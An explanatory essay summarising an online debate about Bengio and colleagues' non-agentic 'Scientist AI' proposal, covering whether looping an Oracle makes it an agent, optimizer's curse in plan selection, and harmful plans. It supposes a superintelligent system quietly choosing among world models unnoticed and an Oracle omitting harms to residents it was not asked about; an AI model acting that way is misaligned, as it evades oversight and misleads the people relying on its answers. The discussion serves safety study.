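Bengio and colleagues acknowledge that someone could turn Scientist AI into an agent by repeatedly asking it what to do next to reach a goal, carrying out the answer, and reporting the results. Commenters on an online summary of their paper, also called *Superintelligent Agents Pose Catastrophic Risks*, discuss how safe the system would still be when used this way.

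One critic liked the direction but thought the paper drew too sharp a line between agents and other systems. A program that rates chess moves becomes a chess player as soon as somebody plays its top-rated move, even though the program hasn't changed. The critic also doubted that the training objective would leave only one possible system. Several models of the world might fit all the data but give different answers about what people can't observe, and a superintelligent system could choose among them without anyone noticing.

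A defender replied that training methods lie on a spectrum. At one end, a developer rewards a system for a company's share price over several years of rapid decisions, which would almost certainly produce a powerful agent. At the other end, the training signal depends only on the answers, not on what they cause. The defender thought an agent might still emerge by accident there, but that this was much less likely. Another commenter suggested that if the safer method needs more computing power to reach the same ability, the extra computing power might bring back some of the danger.

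Someone else claimed that an Oracle is an agent if people act on its advice in any way, but the defender's answer was more convincing. An agent's outputs are dangerous because it selects them to bring about a result, so if people change how they respond, it changes its outputs to get the same result. Except in cases like the bank forecast, an honest Oracle gives the same answer whether people intend to follow it, ignore it or do the opposite.

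The defender accepted that connecting an Oracle to the world in a continuous loop could be as dangerous as training an agent over long periods, but thought that asking it for a plan was much less worrying. The other side thought this was plausible but not certain. Another commenter asked about a user who requests code for a robot and installs it without reading it. The Oracle's honesty gives little protection in that case, because the user is no longer making the decisions.

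Asking an Oracle for the *best* plan also tends to select one whose chance of success it has overestimated. Suppose it estimates the chance of success for each of a million plans, every plan really has a 50% chance, and the estimates have random errors with a standard deviation of five percentage points. The highest estimate will be about 74%. With only ten plans, it would be about 58%. An ideal Scientist AI would avoid this by allowing for its own uncertainty, but a real one could only approximate the ideal.

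The search may also favour harmful plans if harm makes success more likely. For example, sealing off a city might have the best chance of ending a disease outbreak but leave the residents without food. An honest Oracle would say so if someone asked about the residents, but it could answer the question about the outbreak without mentioning them.
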